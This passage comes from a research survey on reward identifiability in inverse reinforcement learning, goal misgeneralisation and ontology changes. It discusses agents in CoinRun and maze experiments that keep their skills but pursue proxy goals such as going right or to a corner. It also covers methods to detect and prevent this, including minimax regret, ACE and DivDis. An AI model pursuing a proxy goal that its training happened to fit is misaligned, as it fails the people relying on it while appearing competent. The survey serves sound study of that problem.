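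With |S| states, observing one expert leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one potential for each state. Two experts who share a reward leave 2|S| numbers, but both sets must lead to the same reward, which gives a system of equations. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors, and I the identity matrix. Each action contributes a row of blocks [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ], and the rows stack into one matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent constraints, and it is one less than the number of unknowns because behaviour cannot reveal the constant.

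Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one has a higher discount factor, which makes it more patient than the other.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment contains a variable nobody's actions affect, such as the weather or, for a small investor, the stock market, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, a reward for good harvests and a reward for good harvests plus a large bonus for sunshine both explain a farmer's behaviour, because the farmer cannot change the weather. The difference between the two rewards is harmless as long as that remains true, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that inherited the learned reward and could change the weather.

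### Does large size solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that one expert is usually sufficient after all, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the environment has very many states. Let P be the table of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, averaged over the actions it takes. A learned reward that fits the expert can differ from the true one by an amount b(s), and with f an unknown function of the state, these amounts satisfy

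b = (γP − I)f

They take γ close to 1 and conclude that the reward is settled up to a constant if

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Nobody knows P in a realistic task, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. For each state, they draw one random number for every possible next state and scale the numbers to sum to 1. They then use random matrix theory to study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. They prove that one singular value is exactly zero and that, with high probability, the rest get close to 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed the same pattern. On this basis, they attribute poor transfer to the training algorithms rather than to AIRL itself.

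The random model describes most environments poorly because it lets the expert jump from any state to any other in one step. In the crate room, each of the 72 states leads to at most four others. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to environments with some obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider.

A bigger problem is that the rank condition is not sufficient. The simplest demonstration uses part of an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Whatever the agent does, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 with probability 0.25. This gives

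P − I = [ −0.25  0.25 ; 0.75  −0.75 ]

The second row is −3 times the first, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1, and the condition holds. But the actions have no effect, so the expert picks them at random, and it would do the same under any reward that depends only on the state. A reward of −1 in state 1 therefore fits its behaviour perfectly. An agent that uses this reward in an environment where actions do have an effect will try to avoid the state that the expert's reward favoured.

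The condition doesn't detect this because P averages over actions, and an expert reveals its reward only through differences between actions. The same example is a problem for the theorem of Fu and colleagues. Either state can follow either state, so the states are linked in their sense, yet the wrong reward still fits.

Rolland and colleagues give a test that avoids the mistake. It subtracts each action's transition table from that of a reference action, stacks the differences into a matrix and requires that matrix to have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state example all the differences are zero, so the matrix correctly fails the test. In a large random environment like the one Zhang and colleagues assume, the matrix would normally pass, but only just. Every action scatters the agent almost evenly over all the states, so the choice of action makes little difference. With 2,500 states, the expected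 value of the next state would typically differ between two actions by about 3 per cent of the spread in value between states. An observer would need a great deal of data to detect such weak preferences.

### Nearly optimal is not enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour designed their full example to challenge the condition for two experts. They add a second environment in which the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β if it is in state 0 and takes one particular action. For any β above zero, however small, the two environments satisfy the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, so in theory two experts are enough to determine the reward.

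That theory assumes that the observer knows both experts' policies exactly. In practice the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations, so it can only look for a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. The true reward with its sign reversed meets that standard, because the first expert is exactly optimal under it and the second falls short by an amount that shrinks towards zero as β does. The observer may therefore learn the reversed reward. In a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can choose to stay or leave, an agent following that reward would tend to leave.

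A rank condition has only two possible results, and it treats two environments that barely differ in the same way as two that differ greatly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. Each expert leaves open a set of possible rewards, which we can picture as a line, and the true reward lies where the two lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Their guarantee has the form

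ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

Here ε̂ is how far the experts may fall short of optimal under the learned reward, θ is the angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The bound ε is the most an agent can lose in any new environment by training on the learned reward. As θ approaches zero, the bound grows too large to be useful. It can also be very loose at larger angles, because the constants cover the worst case.

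They tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. They then tried the learned reward in a south wind, and on a windless grid where each movement command had a new meaning, like the swap at the fork. Transfer improved as the wind became stronger, because stronger wind makes the two experts' environments more different.

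They also show that, with a single expert, a small enough change in the dynamics causes only a small loss if the rewards depend only on state and action and cannot be arbitrarily large. This is compatible with the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which allows disaster after the slightest change, because those disasters require rewards that depend on the next state and have no upper limit. How dangerous a small change is therefore depends on which rewards the learner can represent, which the designer can partly control.

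All of these results assume that the observer correctly models how the expert's behaviour follows from its reward. That was true by construction in the tests by Fu and colleagues, where the expert was a trained agent. Human demonstrators do not follow such simple models, and Skalse and Abate regard this as a separate source of error that better data would not remove.

### The same states throughout

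Nearly all of this work keeps the set of states fixed. The theorems compare environments that share their states and actions and differ only in their dynamics or discount factors. The experiments have the same limitation because a trained reward network needs input in the format it was trained on. The disabled ant has shorter legs, but the reward network must still receive the same kind of description of its body.

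In the crate room, these results apply to the robot that finds a partition in its way. A reward learned from watching somebody push the crate might mistakenly reward the eastward push instead of the crate's arrival in the corner. The theory describes when that mistake is possible and how a second demonstration could correct it. It does not help the robot that comes to believe the room contains twenty loose bricks, because even a perfectly learned reward would still take the crate's square as its input.

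Skalse and colleagues come closest to that case in a brief remark about environments whose reachable states are very different. They say that no guarantee is possible there and that the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another when the data fit both. Their remark concerns states that the learner can describe but has never visited. A network that computes reward from camera images would also produce some number for a half-scattered pile of bricks, but the demonstrations would have had little influence on it. Experiments such as CoinRun show the effects of such tendencies in practice.

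## What does an agent pursue when its training fits more than one goal?

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives its reward directly, but only in the situations that training contains. If two goals require the same behaviour in all of those situations, the agent scores equally well whichever one it adopts, and its inductive bias determines which goal it pursues afterwards. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner has to infer an expert's hidden reward from the expert's behaviour. The result can be goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that nobody intended.

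### Competence in the wrong cause

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation by comparing policies. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ the set of new ones. R is the reward the designers intend, and πᴿ is a policy that maximises it. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if there is some other reward R′ such that

in E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

in E′: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ

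The agent therefore acts like an R′-maximiser everywhere, but like an R-maximiser only in training. In the crate room, if somebody moved the red lamp away from the crate, a robot that had learned to go to the lamp would still take an efficient route to it and would leave the crate alone.

Read literally, this definition covers too much, because one can write down a reward to suit any behaviour. A robot that jerks about at random perfectly maximises a reward for making exactly those movements. Langosco and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a goal is a better explanation of the behaviour than a mere mechanism. For a path τ through the environment, they compare two probabilities:

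p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first, p_agent, is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward R would take the path, averaged over every candidate R and weighted by how plausible R was beforehand, η(R). The second, p_device, is the equivalent average for "devices", which are fixed rules for turning observations into actions. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

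In a test on scripted paths in a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading straight to the goal's old position was an agent's. For a path that wandered until it happened to hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it needs a sensible prior over goals, which is hard to write down. For video games, then, the evidence that an agent has a particular goal comes mostly from watching what it does.

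Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce general skills, because otherwise the agent memorises sequences of actions and performs badly when anything changes. There must also be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are common. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it is easier to detect than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

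### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so each can be different. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. The network's only input was the screen's pixels. The only reward came from reaching the coin, which ended the level. Throughout training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to the wall.

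They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The variety of the training levels had taught it to play well in unfamiliar layouts, but every one of those levels had the coin at the right-hand end, so the agent could not learn from them which of the two mattered.

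To see how much the coin's position needed to vary, they trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different fractions of the levels. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and went to the end, and separately how often it died or got stuck, which would indicate a lack of skill. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often agents went to the end without it, and higher fractions reduced this further.

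An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a coin out of place missed it less often than this baseline, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

A little variety helped less in a second game, in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

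### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent could have learned to "go right" or to "go to the wall", since both fit its behaviour. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The actor, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, went right, but another part, the critic, gave its highest estimates near the wall. Proximal policy optimisation trains the two together, and the critic guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward to expect from the current situation. The researchers examined the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall,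 yet the actor walked straight past that point. Neither the actor's behaviour nor the critic's estimates matched the designers' intended goal, which was the coin. It is reasonable to speak of the goal that the agent's behaviour fits, but the agent's parts did not all share a single goal.

Explanations of these failures can also be too simple. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also tested agents on a green line against a red one. Their choices there correlated clearly with their choices between the gem and the red line, and the paper traces some agents' apparent preference for shape to an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Screens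 make yellow from red and green light, so an agent that looks for its target in the green channel would see the yellow gem and miss the red line, while an agent that uses the red channel could see both. Which channel an agent settles on may depend only on the random numbers used at the start of training.

In both games with a corner or an end wall, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, but an agent can also learn a proxy that matches less closely. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory,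 which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

### Training for the worst shortfall

Moving the coin in a few levels works if somebody knows that its position is the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that would find such levels by itself.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average score over the training levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99 of 100 levels and elsewhere in the other, and that finding it scores 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese averages 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of that optimum, it may produce the mouse that goes to the corner.

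The alternative measures regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected score. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in 99 of the levels and a regret of 1 in the last. Ordinary training and minimax-regret training then differ as follows, where Λ is a distribution over levels:

ordinary: max_π V(π; Λ), with Λ fixed in advance

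minimax regret: min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

In the second line, an adversary chooses the distribution that maximizes the policy's regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses only levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The average regret then rises from 0.01 to 1, which makes the mistake obvious.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result about each objective. The result for ordinary training concerns distinguishing levels, where an agent that pursues the proxy can lose a substantial part of the intended reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and training comes within ε of the optimum. If α is no greater than ε, some policy passes ordinary training and still pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on inductive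 bias, which the theorem does not model.

The result for minimax regret is a guarantee. Because the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in every level. That policy has zero regret whatever the adversary does, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary and covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

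(It might seem simpler to train on the levels with the lowest scores, without subtracting the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried that, and for most training mixtures the adversary filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese at all. An impossible maze has a regret of zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no use for it.)

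### How the real adversaries did

Practical methods only approximate that adversary. One stores levels in which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. Both have to estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best possible score in a level. They can use the highest score the agent has achieved there so far. In these small mazes, a program can also calculate the best possible score exactly, which would not be possible in a realistic task.

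The tests used three grid worlds based on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. Ordinary training misgeneralised in the corner and keys worlds until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished between the goals. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough. Every regret-based method was reliable at 1 per cent in the corner world, and some remained reliable at lower percentages. ACCEL with exact regret was reliable in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

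In the world with the dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent misgeneralisation than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

Each method with estimated regret still misgeneralised below some threshold, because the adversary cannot keep replaying a level it rarely encounters. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, they found blind spots, positions where an otherwise reliable mouse did badly. In the world with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck in a level with few chests, so its best score so far was a poor estimate of the best possible score. Its regret in those levels looked small, so the adversary passed over them, although they were the levels that mattered.

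When training provided no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. By allowing such edits, the designers had in effect specified what sort of thing might vary.

All of these percentages depend on the experimental setup. The researchers had deliberately made the dish conspicuous by repeating its position in six channels of the mouse's input, against one channel for the cheese. When they gave the dish only one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun presumably also depends on how easy the end of a level is to detect.

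A more basic limit is that the method needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Minimax regret reliably brings such cases into training, but what counts as success in them has to be specified some other way.

### The ACE agent

Aligned AI, an Oxford company founded by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, tried to do without reward in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), on CoinRun.

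The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which gave it examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example contained a bar whose shade of grey represented the latest action, and the last two images, because a single image does not show which way the character is moving. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward information. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.

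ACE compared the new images with the old examples and produced two candidate rewards. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and R₁ to reaching the coin. A person can look at one high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the one that shows success. This one bit of information selected R₁. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate R₁ as the reward. This added only 0.05 per cent to the original 200 million steps, so extra practice is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

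There was also a cautious version that did not ask anybody. It maximised the average of R₀ and R₁.

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues had. They also wrote a baseline that understands nothing and switches at random between moving right and moving diagonally up or down to the right. They tested the agents on tens of thousands of levels with the coin in a random place:

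| | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| always-right baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| cautious ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, because 16.20 divided by 3.63 is about 4.5. In raw terms, the ACE agent got the coin about 1.2 times as often as the standard agent. It missed the coin in about 28 per cent of levels, compared with about 41 per cent for the standard agent.

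Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, since an agent that just runs to the right will get the coin by accident in more than half of the levels. But the ratio is very sensitive to the baseline because the standard agent beat it by only 3.63 points. If the simple baseline had got the coin in 50.5 per cent of levels instead of 55.5, the ratio would have been about 2.5. Armstrong and colleagues also think it plausible that the standard agent's 3.63 points come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If so, it was not seeking the coin at all, and the ratio means little. The 12.57-point difference between the two agents is a better summary.

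The 71.70 per cent figure is harder to judge because the comparison includes no agent trained on the true reward with the coin in random places. The remaining misses could come from poor skill, the wrong goal, or hard levels. The ACE agent's behaviour does support the claim that its goal changed. In one level it turns back for a coin that it has jumped over, while the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall. In another, the coin lies close to some monsters. The standard agent stays at the left, but the ACE agent goes straight for the coin, since the level ends before the monsters can reach it.

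Armstrong and colleagues write that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. That is accurate for the cautious version, which gained 6.29 points over the standard agent. The other 6.28 points came with a human's choice, which is information about the reward. ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two, so the choice supplied only one bit, and it was easy to make because the picture showed a coin. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, a report for Fortune, describes the algorithm as testing for itself which objective fits the new data better. In the experiment, a person decided, and Armstrong and colleagues left automatic selection for later work.

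ACE's algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it finds its candidates. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many new levels. The scores also cannot be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. One of them confirmed the difference to Armstrong and colleagues but considered their scoring reasonable.

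### A public relative of ACE

Armstrong and colleagues place ACE among "diversification" methods, which learn several hypotheses from the same data and then choose one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes another such method, DivDis, whose code is public. DivDis classifies images and text and does not control an agent.

Their running example is a set of photographs in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier could learn the animals or the backgrounds and be right every time. DivDis trains one network with two or more output "heads", each of which must label the training pictures correctly. It also shows the heads unlabelled pictures from the new setting, where cows may stand on sand, and penalises each pair of heads for the information that one head's answers give about the other's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence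 that de Blanc used for the corridors, applied here to the heads' answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂:

D( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) )

Mutual information is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent. Training for independence tends to make one head settle on the animals and the other on the backgrounds. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because the second head could use the same feature as the first and give the opposite answer. Once the heads are trained, a person labels a few of the pictures on which they differ most, perhaps only one of a cow in the desert, and the method keeps the head that gets them right.

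Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, which was 82.4 per cent for DivDis and 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of networks. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two ordinary networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0 per cent, so most of DivDis's gain came from producing different hypotheses. The results were weaker on celebrity portraits, where worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent for DivDis and 81.1 per cent for an older method when it could use group labels for tuning.

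*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that diversification methods work less well as the unlabelled data come to resemble the training data, which makes sense, since the heads then have nothing to differ about. DivDis also misses the true hypothesis when the training correlation is reversed in the unlabelled data. If every cow now stands on sand and every camel on grass, a head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds give opposite answers to every picture. Each head's answer then determines the other's, so the penalty drives the heads away from the pair of hypotheses a designer would want.

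In CoinRun with randomly placed coins, reaching the right-hand end is only weakly related to reaching the coin, so the task avoids both extremes and is a favourable case for this family of methods. We cannot judge whether ACE would have the same trouble as DivDis in a less favourable case without knowing how ACE works.

### The coin is still a coin

After the coin moves, the agent in these tests still gets the same kind of image, with the same walls, monsters and coin, and has the same buttons to press. The reward function needs no translation either, so the experiment isolates underspecification without introducing a new ontology.

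One might object that this describes the game as its programmers see it, and that the agent's own representation of the game is what counts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about that. In its experiments, a standard CoinRun agent could ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain. This helped, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked as well or better.

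To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs to decide when the expert should take over. One received the screen image and called the expert in 11.4 per cent of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen and called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent). It seemed to have learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The invisible-coin comparison by Langosco and colleagues hints at slight sensitivity to the coin, so it may be safer to say that the internal state hardly represents it.

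If that is correct, the agent's ontology never properly included "coin", although the designers' did. This mismatch could be dangerous in a more capable system, but it existed from the beginning of training and was not caused by moving the coin. In an ontological crisis, an agent loses the terms of its own goal. That did not happen here, because "right" meant the same in the new levels as in the old ones, and the agent kept going right.

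## Is there a correct answer for a goal after the world model changes?

In CoinRun, the coin was clearly the right target because the game's programmers had attached the reward to it. But the robot's rule about a crate doesn't settle the value of a half-scattered pile of bricks. Stuart Armstrong has argued that ontology changes typically leave such questions open, and that toy models of them are misleading. If he is right, experimenters who mark an agent right or wrong after the change are using an answer they added themselves.

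### Diamonds from heavier carbon

Armstrong's example is about as small as an ontology change can be. An agent makes diamonds, and all the carbon in its training was carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons in its nucleus. The training examples marked carbon-12 diamonds as good, and other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements as bad. The agent then gets hold of some carbon-13, which has one more neutron. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

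| | Any carbon counts | Only carbon-12 counts |
|---|---|---|
| carbon-12 as diamond | good | good |
| carbon-12 as graphite | bad | bad |
| another element | bad | bad |
| carbon-13 as diamond | good | bad |

(About one per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, so an agent that trained on real diamonds would have met it already. The example needs unusually pure training material.)

Armstrong concludes that there is no answer to what this agent should do with carbon-13. A method can produce an answer only by adding an assumption. For instance, De Blanc's structural matching would probably count carbon-13, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemistry. That is a sensible way to match them, but it assumes that chemical behaviour was what mattered about the diamonds.

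Chemists classify carbon-13 as carbon because they define an element by its number of protons. They chose that definition because it suits chemistry, but the agent's goal may have nothing to do with chemistry. A similar question about chimpanzees matters more. Someone who had met only humans and rocks could easily sort the world into persons and things. After meeting a chimpanzee, they could learn everything about its brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

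Researchers usually start with easy cases and build up, but Armstrong thinks this can mislead them. For example, experienced people often make decisions by thinking of one course of action and taking it if no constraint rules it out. A toy problem with three options and a utility for each would not be a first step towards understanding that process. With ontology changes, simplifying the case removes the information that might have answered the question.

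### What a fuller case adds

Agents seldom make diamonds for their own sake. Carbon-13 will do for a wedding ring, since no wearer could tell the difference, but it may be a contaminant in a quantum sensor, because its magnetic nuclei disturb the device. A larger purpose can therefore settle what the narrow goal left open, just as knowing about the window or the lamp would have settled where the corridor agent should stand. But the larger purpose has its own ontology, so this only works if the new discovery leaves that purpose intact, as the discovery of isotopes does for a wedding.

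Without a larger purpose, the agent may still have other goals. Armstrong imagines a humanlike agent with an odd fondness for diamonds. If it also loves beauty, it could accept carbon-13 as readily as carbon-12, but it could refuse carbon-13 if it is obsessed with purity. Armstrong grants that such goals give only weak guidance, because an agent can love beauty and still care about isotopes.

The most direct help comes from preferences about how a goal should extend to a new world model. For example, a designer might want the agent to treat things as equivalent whenever they serve the same uses, or to ask before acting on a new distinction. Armstrong advises that we stop looking for a general formula for ontology changes, and instead work out how we would want agents to handle them and build that in.

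This guidance doesn't require a large model. We could add a jeweller with a customer to the diamond example, or a lamp to the corridor, and still be able to analyse either example by hand. Armstrong's argument is therefore stronger against experiments that give an agent a goal with no context than against small experiments in general.

### Who supplies the ground truth

An experimenter needs a ground truth to score an agent's behaviour against. In the maze, ant and CoinRun experiments, this was a reward fixed in advance by the researchers or built into the game. In the ACE experiment, a person chose it from two candidates. The states meant the same thing before and after the change, so the experimenters' answer still applied afterwards.

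An experiment on carbon-13 would have no correct answer to carry over from the old world model. Suppose researchers train a hundred diamond makers from different random starting points, and seventy use carbon-13 while thirty reject it. If the researchers accept either isotope, the success rate is 70 per cent. If they want isotopic purity, it is 30 per cent, although the agents did the same things. The split is a real finding about inductive bias, but the success rate also depends on the researchers' preference.

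So Armstrong's argument implies that a bare toy model can't show whether an agent extended its goal correctly. Researchers can still test whether the agent keeps making carbon-12 diamonds or crashes like Wei Dai's robot. They can also test whether agents with the same training extend the goal in the same way, and whether an agent notices that its training didn't settle how to extend it.

The argument may also prove too much, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. Labelled photographs of cats and dogs fit a rule that swaps the two labels for photographs taken after 2030, yet nobody concludes that a photograph from 2031 has no right label. So training that fits two rules doesn't by itself show that a question has no answer. With cats and dogs, one rule is far more natural than its rivals, while with carbon-13 two rules seem about equally natural. If we could say what makes a concept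 natural, and show that natural concepts survive a change of model, more goals would have a correct translation than Armstrong's example suggests.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to do this mathematically in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Latent variables are quantities that a model includes but nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variables determine hers, whatever his model looks like.

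Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once we know Λ, seeing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

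Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twenty times. X₁ is the first ten flips, X₂ is the last ten, and Λ is which coin was drawn. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips of a known coin are independent. Redundancy holds approximately. Ten flips reduce the uncertainty about the coin from one bit to an average of about 0.003 bits, and a guess based on either half is wrong less than once in a thousand tries.

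Suppose Bob has never heard of biased coins and explains the runs of heads by a hidden magnet under the table. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent variable that satisfies mediation determines any latent variable that satisfies redundancy. Each half of the flips is enough to identify the coin, so the two halves share that information. Bob's model satisfies mediation only if the magnet's setting accounts for everything the halves share, so the setting must also identify the coin. The uncertainty about Alice's coin, given Bob's magnet, is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which is about 0.005 bits here.

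Their example uses a coin that could have any bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, so the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins close to fair, so the concept "mostly heads" is very stable for most coins but unreliable for these.

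Naturalness is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob might simply use X₁ as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's concept has to be recoverable even from that model, so X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

This is a strong argument that the goal of de Blanc's temperature agent had a correct translation all along. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives about the same temperature as any other, and chunks that are far apart are otherwise nearly independent. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. If the new quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common, it must determine the temperature, even if it has no term for atoms. But the theorem proves only that the translation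 exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, somebody still has to find which terms in each model refer to the same thing.

The guarantee depends on Alice and Bob assigning the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. This condition may not hold in an ontological crisis, because an agent normally adopts a new model when it predicts something better than the old one. But the two models may disagree about other observations, so the theorem still covers an agent whose new physics doesn't change its predictions about the gas.

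The theorem does not solve the diamond maker's problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be measurements taken at the two ends of a sample. During training, "carbon in a diamond structure" and "carbon-12 in a diamond structure" were always true or false together, so they are the same variable in a theorem about probabilities. Once the agent has handled plenty of both isotopes, either end of a uniform sample reveals its structure and its isotope, so the natural latent is the pair. The conditions identify both distinctions as real features of the world, but they don't determine whether a diamond maker should care about the isotope. Armstrong therefore seems to be right about carbon-13, but wrong if the example is meant to represent every change of ontology.

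### Translating a goal by weighted sums

Human feedback poses a similar translation problem, because a person and an AI system may describe the same events in different terms. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to learn what a person wants when that person misunderstands what the system did. They represent the person's ontology as a list of features and a function λ that gives every trajectory a strength for each feature. A trajectory ξ is one complete course of events, and its value is

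G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), summed over the features ω

R(ω) is how much the person likes feature ω. A second function, ε, gives how strong the person believes each feature is after seeing an observation, and these beliefs can be wrong.

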